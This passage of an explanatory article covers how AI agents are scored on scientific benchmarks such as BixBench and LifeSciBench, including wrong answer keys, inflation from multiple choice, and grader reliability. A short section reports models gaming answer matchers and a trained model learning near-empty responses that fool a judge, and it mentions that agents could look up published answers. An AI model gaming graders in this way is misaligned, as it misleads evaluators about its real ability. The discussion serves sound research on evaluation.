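Phylo also had a commercial interest in the result, and its own agent, Biomni Lab, gained the most. Phylo has published the questions with a list of every revision, so other researchers can check whether the changes favoured its agent.

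### Scores on the 50 verified questions

Several groups have since reported scores on BixBench-Verified-50, but not all of them used the same format.

| Agent | Open response | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | not reported |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | not reported |
| BioAgents | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 78.0% | not reported |
| Speak to a Protein with GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | not reported |
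| Biomni Lab | 88.7% | not reported |
| K-Dense Web | 90.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 with added skills and web access | 98.0% | not reported |
| Axon | not reported | 89.2%, or 92.0% with voting |

Axon's 92.0%, apparently one of the highest scores, comes from an easier test. According to Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence*, the company ran Axon five times on each question, used multiple choice without an option to abstain, and scored the majority vote. Mirror Physics nevertheless describes the result as in line with Biomni Lab's.

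The BioAgents results show how misleading that comparison could be. In bio-xyz's *bio-benchmark*, from the project behind Weidener and colleagues' agent, the agent scored 71.3% in open response, 85.1% in multiple choice with an abstention option and 90.0% in forced choice, with 550 answers in each format. If the answer options raised Axon's score by as much, its open-response score would be close to 70%.

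Random guessing would have raised BioAgents' 71.3% to only 78.5%, so cleaning up the questions did not make the two formats agree. Near misses and strict grading of the open answers (covered in the next section) may explain much of the remaining 11.5-point gap.

*Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports the highest score and does not mention answer options. GPT-5.5 got 49 of the 50 questions right, using written guides to common scientific tools and databases. Without web access, GPT-5.4 scored 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84.0%, and they mostly failed when they lacked a database or program the question required. The verified questions are public, so an agent with web access could in principle also find the answers. Checking GPT-5.5's run records for this would make its score more convincing.

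Small differences in the table mean little, because each question is worth two points. K-Dense Web leads Biomni Lab by less than one question.

### When several agents give the same "wrong" answer

The remaining errors on the verified set include some that several agents share. K-Dense lists the five questions that its agent missed:

| Key | K-Dense Web's answer | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| 5.81 | 5.831 | Exact text |
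| 2.68 | 2.56 | Judge model |
| Between 55 and 56 | 56.47 | Numerical range |
| CDKN1A | CCND1 | Exact text |
| 7.7 × 10⁻⁵⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | Judge model |

Axon gave the same answers as K-Dense Web to the 2.68 question and the CDKN1A question, and all five of its runs agreed each time. Five random picks among four options would all land on the same distractor only about 0.3% of the time, so unanimous wrong answers suggest a consistent cause, which could be a bad key or a mistake the agents share.

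The CDKN1A question is about gene "essentiality", meaning how much cells need a gene. In the data file, a more negative score means that cells need the gene more. An agent that treats the raw score as essentiality gets the wrong sign for every correlation, which reverses the ranking of the genes. GPT-5.5's only error on the verified set was the same choice of CCND1.

Mirror Physics blames the wording of the question, but Phylo lists misreading the direction of essentiality scores as a real gap in agents' biological knowledge. The answer key seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "essentiality", but agents built on different models made the same error, which shows that the wording misleads competent readers. Experts can agree on the facts of a failure and still disagree about whether to blame the agent.

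The 2.68 question has a similar ambiguity. It supplies a file of DNA variants that wrongly treats a bacterium as having two copies of each chromosome. Mirror Physics calculated the answer from that file by hand and also got a result that didn't match the key. Its staff consider the file misleading, though a careful analyst might have noticed the problem and made a new file. After the staff told Axon to ignore the file and clarified "essentiality", Axon answered both questions correctly, as well as a third with the same ambiguity.

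### Asking experts to solve the questions from scratch

A review that starts from agents' failures can miss faults that help agents, such as a wrong answer key that matches a common mistake. LatchBio avoided this when it reviewed SpatialBench, its benchmark of 159 tasks on where genes are active within tissues. According to LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench*, experts attempted every task using only the prompt and data, and the benchmark's own program graded their answers.

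Six experts passed 94 of the 159 tasks in the first round. Many had rushed, so LatchBio gave the 65 failed tasks to new experts, along with 10 tasks that had passed. The new experts passed 8 of those 10 but only 21 of the 65. At the same 80% rate, about 52 of the 65 should have passed if they had been no harder than the others and equally well specified. LatchBio kept the 115 tasks that at least one expert had passed. Agents scored 11.6 points higher on these than on the full set, and their ranking stayed the same. Some of that gain may come from dropping tasks that were hard rather than faulty.

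In one of the rejected solutions, an expert had to select the tissue spots where a collagen gene was most active and measure how closely two other genes varied together there. The program's expected correlation was 0.62, but the expert found 0.85. The expert noted that the figure depends heavily on how the analyst normalises the data. Both figures support the conclusion that the two genes are strongly active together in bone, which the expert had correctly selected.

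### Wrong keys in physics

Reviewers have found many faults in physics questions too, although these should involve fewer unstated choices than questions about messy biological data. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six benchmarks and classify 308 apparent model errors. The physicists blamed the question or its key for 194 (63%), the grader for 95, and the model for only 19.

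One question asked for the lowest energy of a model of a magnet but didn't define the mathematical operators in it. Two standard conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer fixed the question by writing out the full formula.

On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. This finds unfair failures efficiently but can't find undeserved passes, so the 6% figure doesn't measure how often models' answers are wrong overall.

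Even world experts can write incorrect answer keys. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from theoretical physicists. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of them, though at first it appeared to have failed several more. When the physicists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. The answers were numbers that are hard to guess, so the agreement is strong evidence that Astra had done the calculations correctly.

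Chandra and colleagues also found two problems with unstated conventions. They widened the key to accept every convention that the tested agents had used.

### How options hide or reveal a fault

If Chandra and colleagues had turned their problems into multiple choice, the options would have come from the faulty solutions. Astra's correct answers would probably have been missing, so it would have had to choose a wrong number. The experts would then have seen only which option it picked and had no reason to recheck their work.

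Visible options can make a wrong answer key even harder to detect, because an agent that abandons a correct analysis to match one of the options might be marked correct.

Widely spaced options hide differences in method. In the invented microRNA example, reasonable analysts could answer 34.3% or 40%. If the options were 12%, 34%, 60% and 85%, both would choose 34%, and nobody would notice that the question has two defensible answers. If the options were 28%, 34%, 40% and 46%, the analyst who got 40% would choose it and be marked wrong. Asking for the conclusion instead of the number can also hide the problem. In the bone example, both analysts would have picked the same interpretation.

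Options can also help expose a fault, because identical picks are easy to count. Axon's unanimous choices led Mirror Physics to the suspect questions. Open answers contain more information, since two agents that both report 2.56 have probably done the same calculation, but someone has to decide which answers are close enough to count as the same.

Language models can search benchmarks for faults without waiting for agents to fail. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that checked 168 benchmarks and reported critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. People still need to check such reports. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, five auditing models each reported between 43 and 114 problems in the 50 BixBench questions, while the experts' revisions addressed 24. Some of the extra reports may be real faults that the experts missed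 or chose not to fix.

### Ways to repair a question

The most direct way to fix a question is to state the method in it. Weidener and colleagues recommend that questions specify any filtering, normalisation and statistical test that would change the answer, and that developers publish the reference analysis as a runnable notebook. For Bix-60, naming the five files would be enough. However, each added instruction makes the task less realistic.

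Numerical tolerances work well for small differences, such as 5.831 against 5.81, but badly when two methods give answers that are far apart. To accept the expert's 0.85 in the bone example, a range centred on 0.62 would have to run from 0.39 to 0.85, and that range would also admit the results of many careless analyses.

A list of accepted answers suits that case better. The key could accept values close to 0.62 or 0.85, each tied to a named way of normalising the data. A list based on the answers that earlier agents gave, as in *TheoPhysEval*, may leave out a convention that a later agent uses.

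Another approach is to set the pass mark by its scientific meaning. In BixBench3, where agents rebuild the analyses of published studies, Koch and colleagues give each output file a similarity score and pass it at 0.80 or above. Experts chose that threshold so that a passing file would preserve the main biological interpretation of the original. Even with this threshold, the top score on Edison Scientific's leaderboard is 52.3%, which Gemini 4 Argon reached in October 2026.

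When the data are simulated, as in GeneBench-Pro, the answer key doesn't depend on someone's earlier analysis. The developer can also adjust the data until sound and unsound methods give clearly different answers. With real data, those answers may overlap, and then no range of accepted answers can separate them. OpenAI sent 82 of GeneBench-Pro's 129 problems to outside experts, who judged whether the data could identify the target answer and whether the methods were appropriate.

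*Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* reports that different analysis choices led to different results even on a simulated set of brain scans. A developer therefore has to try several reasonable methods on each simulated dataset before setting the range of accepted answers.

For the strain 97 question, a developer could simulate gene counts in which exactly 10.6% of the genes changed in strain 97 also change in strain 99 and in no other strain. Running several standard statistical methods on these counts would show how much sound answers differ from 10.6%. The developer could then make a deliberate mistake, such as including genes that also change in strain 98, and check that the result falls outside the accepted range.

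## How open answers are graded and how far graders agree with experts

An answer key that accepts a sensible range of answers still needs a grader to apply it. A short program can grade a single number. Longer answers need a language model, a simulation or a comparison of whole data files. A grader's mistakes can raise a score, just as lucky guesses can in multiple choice.

### Numbers within a tolerance

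The narrowest method checks whether the agent's number is close enough to the key. Chandak and colleagues set a limit of 1% on the relative error, which they defined as:

|response − key| / mean(response, key)

For the strain 97 question, this rule would accept 10.5%, 10.6% and 10.7%. The table shows the rule applied to four near misses by Weidener and colleagues' agent. The BixBench judge model marked all four wrong in open response.

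| Key | Agent's answer | Relative error | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 patients | 268 | 0.4% | Yes |
| 101,817 DNA variants | 101,853 | 0.04% | Yes |
| 3.83 (change in expression) | 3.87 | 1.04% | No |
| 166 genes | 161 | 3.1% | No |

Part of the gap between BixBench's formats therefore comes from strict grading of the open answers.

No single percentage tolerance suits every question. If the key is 7 genes, only an answer of exactly 7 falls within 1%. Percentage tolerances also work poorly for very small p-values. On one BixBench question, K-Dense Web's answer of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁷ is about two million times the key of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵⁴, yet a biologist would call both results overwhelmingly significant.

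The formula also fails with negative numbers. If the key is −2.40 and the agent answers −5, the mean is negative and the relative error is about −70%, which is below the 1% limit. A language model applying the rule would probably reject the answer, but a program would accept it. Dividing by the absolute value of the mean fixes this.

### Matching an answer to a reference

A program can't easily tell whether two phrases mean the same thing, so in *answer matching* a language model compares them. It receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's response, and outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Chandak and colleagues' instructions require the response to contain at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" would match a reference of "dog", but not the reverse.

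The instructions tell the matcher not to assess whether the response is correct. It only has to compare two answers, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the question.

Chandak and colleagues measured how much this helps on the MATH problems, where a rule-based program supplies the true marks. The last column gives a rough number of wrong marks, calculated from Scott's π, which measures agreement corrected for chance, and the fact that about half of the answers were correct.

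| Grader | Parameters | Sees the key? | Scott's π | Wrong marks per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | Yes | 0.97 | 1 or 2 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 671 billion | Yes | 0.98 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 671 billion | No | 0.72 | 14 |

With the key, a model about 400 times smaller made far fewer mistakes than DeepSeek v3 made without it.

No program can mark exam answers written in words, so two of the study's authors graded them by hand. They graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA-Diamond questions, from four models by different developers. They used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and about five minutes on each set of four responses to a GPQA-Diamond question. The analysis covers only the questions that both graders judged usable without the multiple-choice options.

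When given an answer key to compare responses against, small recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B came close to that level, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models reached it. Models that graded without the key agreed less with the humans, and multiple-choice marks agreed least.

The human graders also compared each response with the reference answer, so any error in that answer would affect both their marks and the matcher's. Agreement between them is evidence that the matcher applies the reference answer properly, but a matcher could agree perfectly with people and still mark a correct analysis wrong. The study also excluded questions with several correct answers, which are common in data analysis.

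Chandak and colleagues tried three matchers, and the choice made little difference to how models ranked. None of the changes in rank was statistically significant. They found no sign that matchers favoured answers from their own model. Averaged over the 17 models tested, open response with Llama 4 Scout as the matcher could cost less in total than multiple choice.

### Judging without a reference answer

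A judge without the answer key has to work out whether a response is correct, which on hard questions can be nearly as difficult as answering them. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini acted as judges, more than 80% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues observed that such judges often accept a response on a superficial reading.

A simple formula gives the effect on a score. If an agent gets a share k of the questions right, and the grader rejects a share m of right answers and passes a share f of wrong ones, the agent's expected score is:

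k(1 − m) + (1 − k)f

With m = 0 and f = 1/K, this is the guessing formula for multiple choice with K options, so a judge that passes a quarter of wrong answers inflates scores as much as random guessing among four options. If a judge passed 10% of wrong answers and rejected no right ones, an agent with a true score of 48.8% would appear to score 53.9%.

Giving the judge an answer key removes most of this problem only if the key is correct for the data. In Zhang and Li's experiments, judges with an outdated key rewarded agents for ignoring changed data.

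### Trying to game the grader

Chandak and colleagues' instructions leave some room for hedged answers, because they allow a response to include additional correct answers but don't require the matcher to check correctness. An agent that wrote "10.6% or 29.8%" would have covered everything in the reference.

*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) reports a later test of such tricks. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro questions under instructions meant to win undeserved marks, such as to give several answers when unsure or to write verbose answers. No trick had meaningful success, but the tricks worked more often when the matcher scored answers on a continuous scale than when it marked them right or wrong. This is a reason to prefer right-or-wrong marking for short answers.

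Training exploits a grader's weaknesses much more than prompting does. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that a model trained against a grader can learn to give nearly empty responses that the grader accepts, even when the grader has a reference answer. A benchmark score is therefore hard to trust if the developer also used the benchmark's grader in training.

### Rating an answer fact by fact

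Many scientific findings have several parts, and an agent may get only some of them right. In HeurekaBench, GPT-4o therefore rates open answers fact by fact. To check its ratings, Panigrahi and colleagues asked 11 experts to score 25 answers on the same five-point scale. The experts were PhD students and postdoctoral researchers from six laboratories, each with at least a year's experience of single-cell data.

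The researchers combined the experts' scores for each reply in two ways, by taking the most common score or the median.

| Agreement with the judge model | Most common expert score | Median expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Replies within one point | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

A rank correlation could be perfect even if the judge rated every reply a point too high. The form of Cohen's kappa used here would be lower, because it penalises the distance between the two scores.

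With only 25 replies, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.90 would run from roughly 0.77 to 0.96. All the replies came from one agent, Biomni running on GPT-OSS-120B, so the check can't show whether GPT-4o favours some models' writing, including its own. Combining 11 experts' judgments also evens out their individual differences, so a single expert would probably agree with the judge less.

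Other studies suggest that judges are better at ranking models than at marking individual answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for planning experiments, gives rank correlations for one of the abilities it tests, predictive reasoning:

| Comparison | Averages for each model | Single runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model with each of two experts | 0.86 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.72 |
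| The two experts with each other | 0.94 | 0.65 |

Averaging over many runs cancels much of the error in individual ratings. The experts also disagreed with each other about single runs, so the judge's weaker agreement with them there doesn't prove it was worse than a person. A judge's verdict on whether one analysis is sound is likely to be far less reliable than the model rankings suggest.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) has similar results for research reports. Its rubric-based scores for 72 reports from six agents had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 with the average ratings of three experts.

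Judge models often agree with one another more than experts do, but this may only mean that the models share the same biases. The judges agreed more than the experts in *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that make scientific visualisations. Twelve experts graded the agents' images, and the researchers dropped two whose ratings consistently differed from the rest before comparing the experts with the judges. This made the human ratings more uniform, but it may have removed legitimate opinions. The paper acknowledges that the experts' disagreements could reflect differences in background or taste.

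### Rubrics with a list of criteria

A rubric can also assign points to each thing a good answer should contain. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, has 750 life-science tasks with 19,020 such criteria, an average of 25 per task. Scientists with industry experience wrote them. A response passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points.

One example task gives the model measurements of gene activity across a slide of cervical cancer tissue. The model must group the measured spots into four clusters, name the main cell type in each, and recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies, with figures to support them.

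| Part of the rubric | Points | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types in the clusters | 30 | Finds that there is no immune cluster (10 points) |
| Possible drug targets | 21 | Gives an odds ratio between 11 and 13 for the target F3 (1 point) |
| Treatment recommendation | 25 | Recommends a drug against the target HER3 (6 points) |

The four figures about F3 are worth 6 of the 76 points. A response could get all four wrong and still score 92%, but it would score zero on a benchmark that graded only the odds ratio.

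A response can also follow the instructions and still fail the rubric. Suppose a response labels every cluster correctly, recommends therapies against F3 and another listed target, TROP2, gives all the F3 figures and includes the expected caveat about immunotherapy. It would earn 45 points, or 59%, and fail. Most of the missing points are for recommending treatments against two other targets, although the task asked for only one or two therapies. Adding criteria to a rubric can add preferences that the task doesn't state, and a response can lose points for not meeting them.

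Partial credit also makes models look better than their pass rates do. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, earned an average of 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports the model's pass rate as 14.8% on tasks with numerical answers and acknowledges that stricter grading may explain some of the gap.

In more than 96% of their reviews, outside experts endorsed the tasks as realistic, well grounded and useful, but these reviews didn't assess the grading. To check the automated grader, Liu and colleagues also had independent experts score a sample of responses with the same rubrics. The main text of their paper doesn't report how closely the experts and the grader agreed.

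*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) checks a rubric grader against an expert. The benchmark has 16 tasks in which agents analyse microscope images. Claude Sonnet 5 judges the quality of each analysis from the saved code, figures and reports, while a program scores the results separately. A cell biologist reviewed 20 runs without seeing Claude's decisions, and both gave a verdict on 922 rubric items.

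The judge and the biologist agreed on 87% of the items, with a kappa of 0.67. The judge passed 27% of the items that the biologist failed, and failed 7% of those that the biologist passed. The 27% is slightly higher than the 25% chance of guessing correctly among four options, so removing the options does not remove score inflation if the grader is this lenient.

The judge's overall pass rate was only two points too high, because most items were actually satisfied and the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out. The mistakes would cancel out less for a weaker agent. An agent that satisfied 30% of the items would score about 47% if the judge made mistakes at the same rates.

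Agreement was lowest, with a kappa of 0.47, on whether the agent had chosen suitable tools. This is an important weakness because choosing methods is one of the main things an open-ended benchmark is meant to test.

Good marks for the analysis were also a weak sign that the result was right. The correlation between the judge's marks and the program's scores was 0.29, and it fell to 0.09 without the runs that almost completely failed. For the biologist's marks, the correlation was −0.03 over the 20 runs. A rubric for the method can add useful detail, but it can't replace a check of the result.

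Judges can also credit an answer just because it is plausible. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two judge models scored an answer at 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on.

### Checking whether a design works

Some questions have too many correct answers to list in an answer key. Primer design is one example. Primers are short pieces of DNA that mark where a laboratory copying reaction called PCR should start and stop. Many different pairs can copy the same stretch of DNA, so a matcher that compares answers with a single reference pair would reject the others.

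In LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues use *checking functions*, programs that test whether an answer has the required properties. For a primer question, the function simulates PCR with the agent's primers. Any pair that produces the right piece of DNA can pass, including one the question writer never thought of.

The same approach works for whole procedures. In 14 tasks, the agent must plan a DNA cloning experiment, specifying the DNA, the enzymes and every step. It writes the plan in a simple formal language so that a program can check the individual parts and then simulate the whole experiment. Guessing is almost useless because a single wrong letter in a long DNA sequence can ruin the design.

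A checking function tests only the properties its author programmed it to test. A primer pair might work in the simulation but fail in a real tube because of something the simulation leaves out. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on how reliable the checks are.

Checking functions suit design questions better than questions about data. For strain 97, a program could check that the agent's percentage follows from its gene lists, but the lists might still be wrong.

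### Comparing whole output files

A benchmark can instead grade the lists themselves. If a question asked for the genes that changed only in strain 98, rather than their number, the key would contain 166 genes and the agent's list 161.

The F1 score is the usual measure of overlap between two lists. It is twice the number of shared genes divided by the total length of both lists. F1 would be 0.95 if the lists shared 155 genes, but 0.61 if they shared only 100. A grader given only the gene counts would score these two analyses the same, even though the first is nearly right and the second reached its count mostly by luck.

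In BixBench3, Koch and colleagues grade all 138 output files in this way. Depending on the file, a program measures F1 for the rows, columns, labels or stretches of DNA, and compares numerical values with *Lin's concordance correlation coefficient*:

2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here, x and y are the published and the agent's values, s_xy is their covariance, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. If each of the agent's values were twice the published one, the ordinary correlation would be 1, but the concordance coefficient would be only 0.67 if the published values also had a mean equal to their standard deviation.

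The program multiplies the measures for a file and compares the product with the pass mark of 0.80. A table that scores 0.92 on each of three measures (rows, columns and values) has a product of 0.78 and fails.

The pass mark comes from a small study in which experts rated 25 files, all made by the model GLM 5.2, from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 meant that any differences from the published file left its main interpretation intact. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the program's scores. The pass mark was set at 0.80, the average score of files rated 4 or 5. Because this is an average, the pass mark rejects some of the files that the experts accepted, unless all of those files scored exactly 0.80.

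A task's score is the share of its files that pass. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average of the 13 models tested, at 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.47. Each model attempted each task only once, so a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is better.

Formatting errors can also affect the ranking. Claude Opus 5 came seventh, with 0.41, largely because it broke the formatting rules in three tasks. In one, it replaced the required column names with its own, and the program treated the columns as missing. Without those three tasks, Opus 5 would have come second with 0.455, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.458. Following a file specification is useful in a real pipeline, but it is a different skill from analysing data.

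Agents have little chance of passing file grading by guessing, because they can't invent a table of thousands of expression values that agrees with the published one. They could still try to download the published results, so a model screens requests for websites outside an approved list and blocks access to the original papers and their processed data.

The main drawback of this approach is that agents can't choose their methods, because their files have to match the originals. Each task specifies the tools, settings and filters that the original researchers used, and an agent may have to reproduce any mistakes they made in order to pass. BixBench3 therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a long analysis plan, but not whether it can write one.

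In BIABench, Pan and colleagues avoid part of this trade-off by letting agents choose their own tools and comparing the resulting files with known results, such as the outlines of cell nuclei. Sound methods should produce similar outlines because an outline describes the specimen rather than the software. A list of differentially expressed genes depends much more on the statistical method, so this approach would be harder to use for the strain 97 data.

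The researchers also tested whether naming a method makes the tasks easier. For two models, they replaced the short instructions with a detailed protocol written by an imaging expert, and the average score rose by 0.01 or less. Scores on individual tasks changed much more. For DeepSeek's V4-Flash model, bacterial tracking rose from 0.32 to 0.94, while cell counting fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of these changes may be run-to-run variation, because scores from three runs with the same instructions differed by more than 0.2 in 40% of agent–task pairs in the main comparison.

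Running the agents costs far more than grading their files. An attempt at a BixBench3 task took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average, and the most expensive attempt cost $525. At the average price, each run through all 20 tasks costs about $860.

### The formats side by side

The table lists the main formats, with rough judgements of how easily an agent could guess its way to a mark.

| Format | What it tests | Guessability | Main grader error | Cost |
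|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice with visible options | Telling the key from the distractors | High: 25% with four options, more if they leak | Almost none in reading the letter | Very low to grade; good distractors take work |
| BixBench's mapped multiple choice | Whether a free answer resembles the key more than the distractors | High: near misses and forced picks earn marks | The mapping model picks an unsuitable option | One short model call |
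| Number within a tolerance | Reaching one numerical result | Low, except for small counts | Rejects results from other sound methods | Very low |
| Answer matching | Reaching one result, in any wording | Low, unless few answers are plausible | Few: 1 or 2 wrong marks per 100 on MATH | Low: total cost similar to multiple choice |
| Judge without a key | Giving an answer that the judge accepts | Moderate: plausible wrong answers can pass | Passes wrong answers | One call, usually to a strong model |
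| Rubric | Separate facts, reasoning and caveats | Moderate: general knowledge can earn some points | Passes unmet criteria: 27% of them in BIABench | High to write, moderate to grade |
| Checking function | Producing any design that works | Very low | Misses faults that the program doesn't test | High to write, low to run |
| Comparison of output files | Carrying out a whole analysis, often by a set method | Very low | Rejects other valid methods and formatting slips | Low to grade, but long agent runs: $43 per task in BixBench3 |
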